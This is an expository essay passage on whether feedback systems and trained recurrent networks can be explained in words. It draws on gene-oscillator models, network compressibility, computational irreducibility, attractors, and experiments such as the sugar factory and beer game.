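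A recurrent network is less circular than Watt's governor because each state affects only later states. Its loop unrolls into a sequence of steps, although hundreds of units may all respond to one another's previous values within a single step. Attractor Models come closer to the circularity van Gelder describes, because the equation that defines their output has that output on both sides.

### First the parts, then a simulation

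Biologists often have to explain mechanisms that run in cycles. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, biologists work out what the parts are and what each one does, then put the parts back together in a computer model to see how the whole behaves.

One example is a model that Brian Goodwin published in 1965. A gene produces messenger RNA (X), which the cell uses to make an enzyme (Y), which makes a repressor (Z), which blocks the gene:

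dX/dt = k₁/(1 + Zⁿ) − k₄X

dY/dt = k₂X − k₅Y

dZ/dt = k₃Y − k₆Z

Each line gives the rate at which a substance forms minus the rate at which it breaks down. The number n is how many repressor molecules must act together to block the gene. When repressor levels are high, the cell makes less messenger RNA and so, later, less repressor. The levels might therefore rise and fall in a cycle or settle.

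Goodwin simulated the equations and wrongly concluded that they would oscillate if n was 2 or 3. Three years later, J. S. Griffith's simulations showed that n had to be about nine or more, which biologists considered unrealistic. More realistic values do work if the model's other terms are also nonlinear. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that this kind of loop makes oscillation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The sentence "the gene's product eventually blocks the gene" is true for every value of n, so it isn't enough to predict whether the loop will oscillate.

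Equations can also fall short as explanations. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. Otherwise it just redescribes the phenomenon. For example, "the next error is half the present one" explains the behavior of a device that measures its error, but only redescribes the behavior of a device that produces the same errors by counting steps.

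Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, answers that some good mathematical explanations do not fit this requirement. These explanations show that many systems behave alike because most of the details that distinguish them make no difference. Trained networks offer some support for this view. Plain and gated RNNs both add up evidence along a line attractor, and that description is useful even though it doesn't mention any particular unit. But a reader can't use it to predict what will happen if someone removes unit 12, because that depends on the individual parts.

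Van Gelder's argument therefore counts against describing some feedback systems as a numbered list of steps, but not against describing them in words at all. A writer can name the parts, say how each affects the others and give the sizes of those effects, though someone may still have to run a simulation to find out how the system behaves.

### How much of a trained network can anyone compress?

The argument from compression applies to any short account, including one in equations or code. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say briefly how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They recommend studying how a network learns, because the learning rule, the architecture and the training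 objective all have short descriptions.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Go players have written many books of advice without finding an equally short guide to perfect play. Lillicrap and Kording think the useful rules of Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of any short list would still add a lot. If there were a million rules, with the second worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the ten best would supply only a fifth of the total value, and the thousand best about half.

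This complexity comes mainly from the world. People know that balloons are often red, that clowns hold them, and that some are made of foil. No formula generates these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. At the time, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed networks by reading them.

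The strongest of three possible claims is that a trained network has no short description of any kind. A counting argument proves this for most possible settings of the weights. If the weights take N bits, there are fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one setting in a thousand can have one. But training doesn't pick weights at random. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In principle, the rules, the training program and the seed for its random numbers are enough to reproduce its weights exactly. That is a very short description, but nobody could use it to predict a move without repeating the training.

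A weaker claim is that a network has no short description in words, even if it has one in some other notation. Strictly, this is nearly the same as the first claim, because anyone can read a short program aloud. An English description may even be shorter, since it can rely on what readers already know. The advantage of code and equations is that they are precise and easier to work with.

The last claim, that the part we care about has no short description, matters most for explaining feedback, and it is often false. The networks that classify reviews need a long list of word weights, but a couple of sentences describe how the loop uses them. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar distinction between a compact learning rule and the incompressible data it absorbs. They also accept that a compact model can work where the world is simple, such as for a reflex that moves the eyes.

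Training sometimes shortens the description too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, discusses "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. The network typically also becomes less complex, as if it had replaced a long list of examples with a rule. This makes short explanations more plausible for tasks that have a rule to find, but gives no reason to expect them for facts about balloons.

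On the other hand, a network can be hard to describe even when it has no facts about the world to store. The 16-unit network in *AlgZoo* works only with lists of random numbers, and it still has no complete short explanation.

Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have proved that a trained network can't be understood. They suggest that someone may find a suitable intermediate language, or that future AI systems may understand networks that people can't. They also wrote that nobody familiar with the methods of 2019 would say those methods gave a good understanding of GPT-2. Researchers have since described some of GPT-2's parts well, including the attention head that suppresses copying, but not the whole model.

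### Short rules without shortcuts

AlphaGo Zero's training program is a short description that takes a huge amount of work to use. Stephen Wolfram's term for this is "computational irreducibility", which means that nobody can find a process's later states with much less work than running it step by step.

For example, take the rule "square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 77". Starting from 2, it gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. The values repeat every four steps, so the value after 1,000 steps is 9. With a divisor hundreds of digits long, the cycle may be far too long to find by running the rule, and nobody knows of another shortcut that works without the divisor's factors.

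Irreducibility counts against an explanation that lets a reader predict a distant state without doing the calculation. It does not count against short descriptions, since the sentence describes both versions completely. It also does not favour equations over words, because a reader who has the equation still has just as much calculation to do.

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can imitate any computer. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, so none can determine whether an arbitrary network of this kind will ever reach a given state. Real networks have limited precision and usually run for a limited number of steps, so the theorem doesn't settle what we can predict about any one of them.

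Even when a distant state can't be predicted, other predictions may be possible, as with Jones's forecasts for chaotic loops. In the squaring example, dividing by a fixed number can leave only a limited number of remainders, so the sequence must eventually repeat. Anyone offering an explanation should therefore state which questions it can answer.

### What settling throws away

A different argument concerns how much detail words can convey. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) use it in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* to explain why people find their experiences hard to describe. The argument relies only on information and attractors, so we can apply it to a network without assuming anything about experience.

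Many starting states can settle into the same attractor, and the attractor alone doesn't show which of them the system started from. Suppose a network's state consists of 100 numbers, each with 256 equally likely values. The state then carries 800 bits of information. If the network settles into one of eight equally likely attractors, what remains is

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

No report based only on the settled state can recover the other 797 bits. Ji and colleagues argue that describing that state in language loses still more information, because words are discrete symbols and the state has many continuous dimensions.

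However, attractors also make states easier to name. Ji and colleagues point out that attractors are separate from one another, so a word can label each one without describing where it lies. In the example, "attractor five" identifies the settled state completely, although the state is still a list of 100 numbers. A label can also restore the state. A person's name, for example, might push the brain's activity into the right region, from which it settles into the pattern for that person's face.

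The lost detail may not matter for an explanation of feedback. If two starting states have led to the same state, the network behaves the same way from then on, regardless of which one it started in. Predicting what it does next requires knowing which attractor it is in and how inputs move it to another, and both may fit in a sentence.

This reply fails for networks that compute before they settle, such as the one that stores its last three inputs and the small ones with onion representations. A line attractor is an intermediate case, because a reader needs to know the network's position along the line, and a word like "high" is too vague. A number with three decimal digits can distinguish 1,000 positions, and language can be as precise as anyone wants if the description is allowed to grow.

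A label also works better for a listener who has the same attractors. Ji and colleagues argue that the less alike two people's minds are, the harder it is for one to convey an experience to the other. A person reading about a network doesn't share its dynamics, so the label "attractor five" won't recreate the network's state in the reader's mind. The reader also needs the rule by which the network's states change. The argument therefore counts against any brief report of a full momentary state, in words or otherwise, but not against describing that rule.

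### Controlling a factory without explaining it

People can have trouble putting feedback into words even when they control it themselves. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports experiments in which practice made people better at controlling simulated systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through the task as they did it.

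One of the systems was a sugar factory. At each step, participants chose how many workers to employ, and the factory's output followed the equation

P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1).

W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, both limited to between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of the steps, the output was also 1,000 tons higher or lower at random. The goal was 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counted as a success.

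The factory is confusing because a steady workforce doesn't produce a steady output. With 900 workers and a previous output of 6,000 tons, the next outputs are 12,000, 6,000 and 12,000, ignoring the random changes. Each step reverses the deviation from 9,000 tons without shrinking it.

Yet one sentence is enough to control the factory: "In hundreds of workers, choose the number halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons." After an output of 6, this gives 7.5, so 7 or 8 will do, and the next output is 8 or 10. So the participants' difficulty shows that people can have a skill without having found the explanation, which Dienes and Berry (1997) also report in their review of this research. It doesn't show that the system has no short verbal explanation.

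Berry and Broadbent also found that people who were better at control tended to be worse at answering questions. Nine of ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.31. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two competing ways of learning, one of which people can't put into words. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) proposed a simpler explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. Someone who keeps the factory near its target sees only a few of the possible changes in output, while someone who controls it badly sees many more. The questions covered the whole range of changes, so they favoured people who had seen more of them.

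In the first experiment, 38 students each had two blocks of 30 attempts. In the second block, students who spent more time on target had seen fewer different changes (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more different changes answered more questions correctly (0.37). A second experiment gave similar results for people who always had the same target. People whose target kept changing saw more of the system's behaviour but answered fewer questions correctly, contrary to the prediction. Too much variety may have made the changes harder to remember.

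The participants may also have been less skilled than they seemed. Buchner and colleagues simulated a strategy of always employing 900 workers, whatever the factory did. This strategy hit the target in an average of 10.3 of 30 attempts, while the students averaged 7.6 in their first block and about 9 in their second. A person could therefore do fairly well without learning anything about the feedback. Buchner and colleagues note that their criticism applies only to the negative correlations. It doesn't explain Berry and Broadbent's other results, such as the finding that instruction improved people's answers but not their control.

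### Delays and too many moving parts

John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) shows how badly people can misjudge a feedback system that is easy to describe. Teams of four ran a simulated beer supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Orders and deliveries took several weeks to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and then held steady, but the teams' orders swung up and down. Their costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule. Many players wrongly blamed wild swings in customer demand.

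Sterman found that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a shop is 12 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. A manager who orders 12 cases every week until the first delivery arrives will receive 36. The remedy can be stated in one short sentence: "Subtract what is already on its way." Later experiments by Croson, Sterman and colleagues suggested that players may also order extra because they don't trust the others to order sensibly. If so, some of the swings come from poor coordination as well as from misunderstanding feedback.

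People also lose track when many parts change together. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* describes Mary Hegarty's experiments on pulley systems. People worked out the movement of one pulley at a time, although all the pulleys moved at once. This works for a simple system, but when more parts interact, people forget some of the effects. A diagram helps by keeping the connections in view, and a simulation keeps track of all of them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore see no reason to treat prose as the main form of explanation.

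In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a stronger case for formal notation. A biologist's diagram might show with an arrow that one molecule activates another, but not how strongly or how fast. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so another engineer can calculate what the radio will do and find the fault. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a similar language because predictions based on vague descriptions are too imprecise to test.

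Much of what Lazebnik wanted was precision, and prose can supply some of it. "This molecule doubles the other's rate of production within a minute" is more useful than an unlabelled arrow. But a prose description of 500 interacting parts would be very hard to use, even if every sentence were precise. A reader would do better to put the numbers in a table and run the model on a computer.

The evidence about people therefore mainly shows a limit of unaided readers. A reader with a computer can turn a precise sentence into a program and run it for as many steps as necessary. The sugar factory doesn't even require a computer, because anyone who knows the halfway rule can control it with mental arithmetic.
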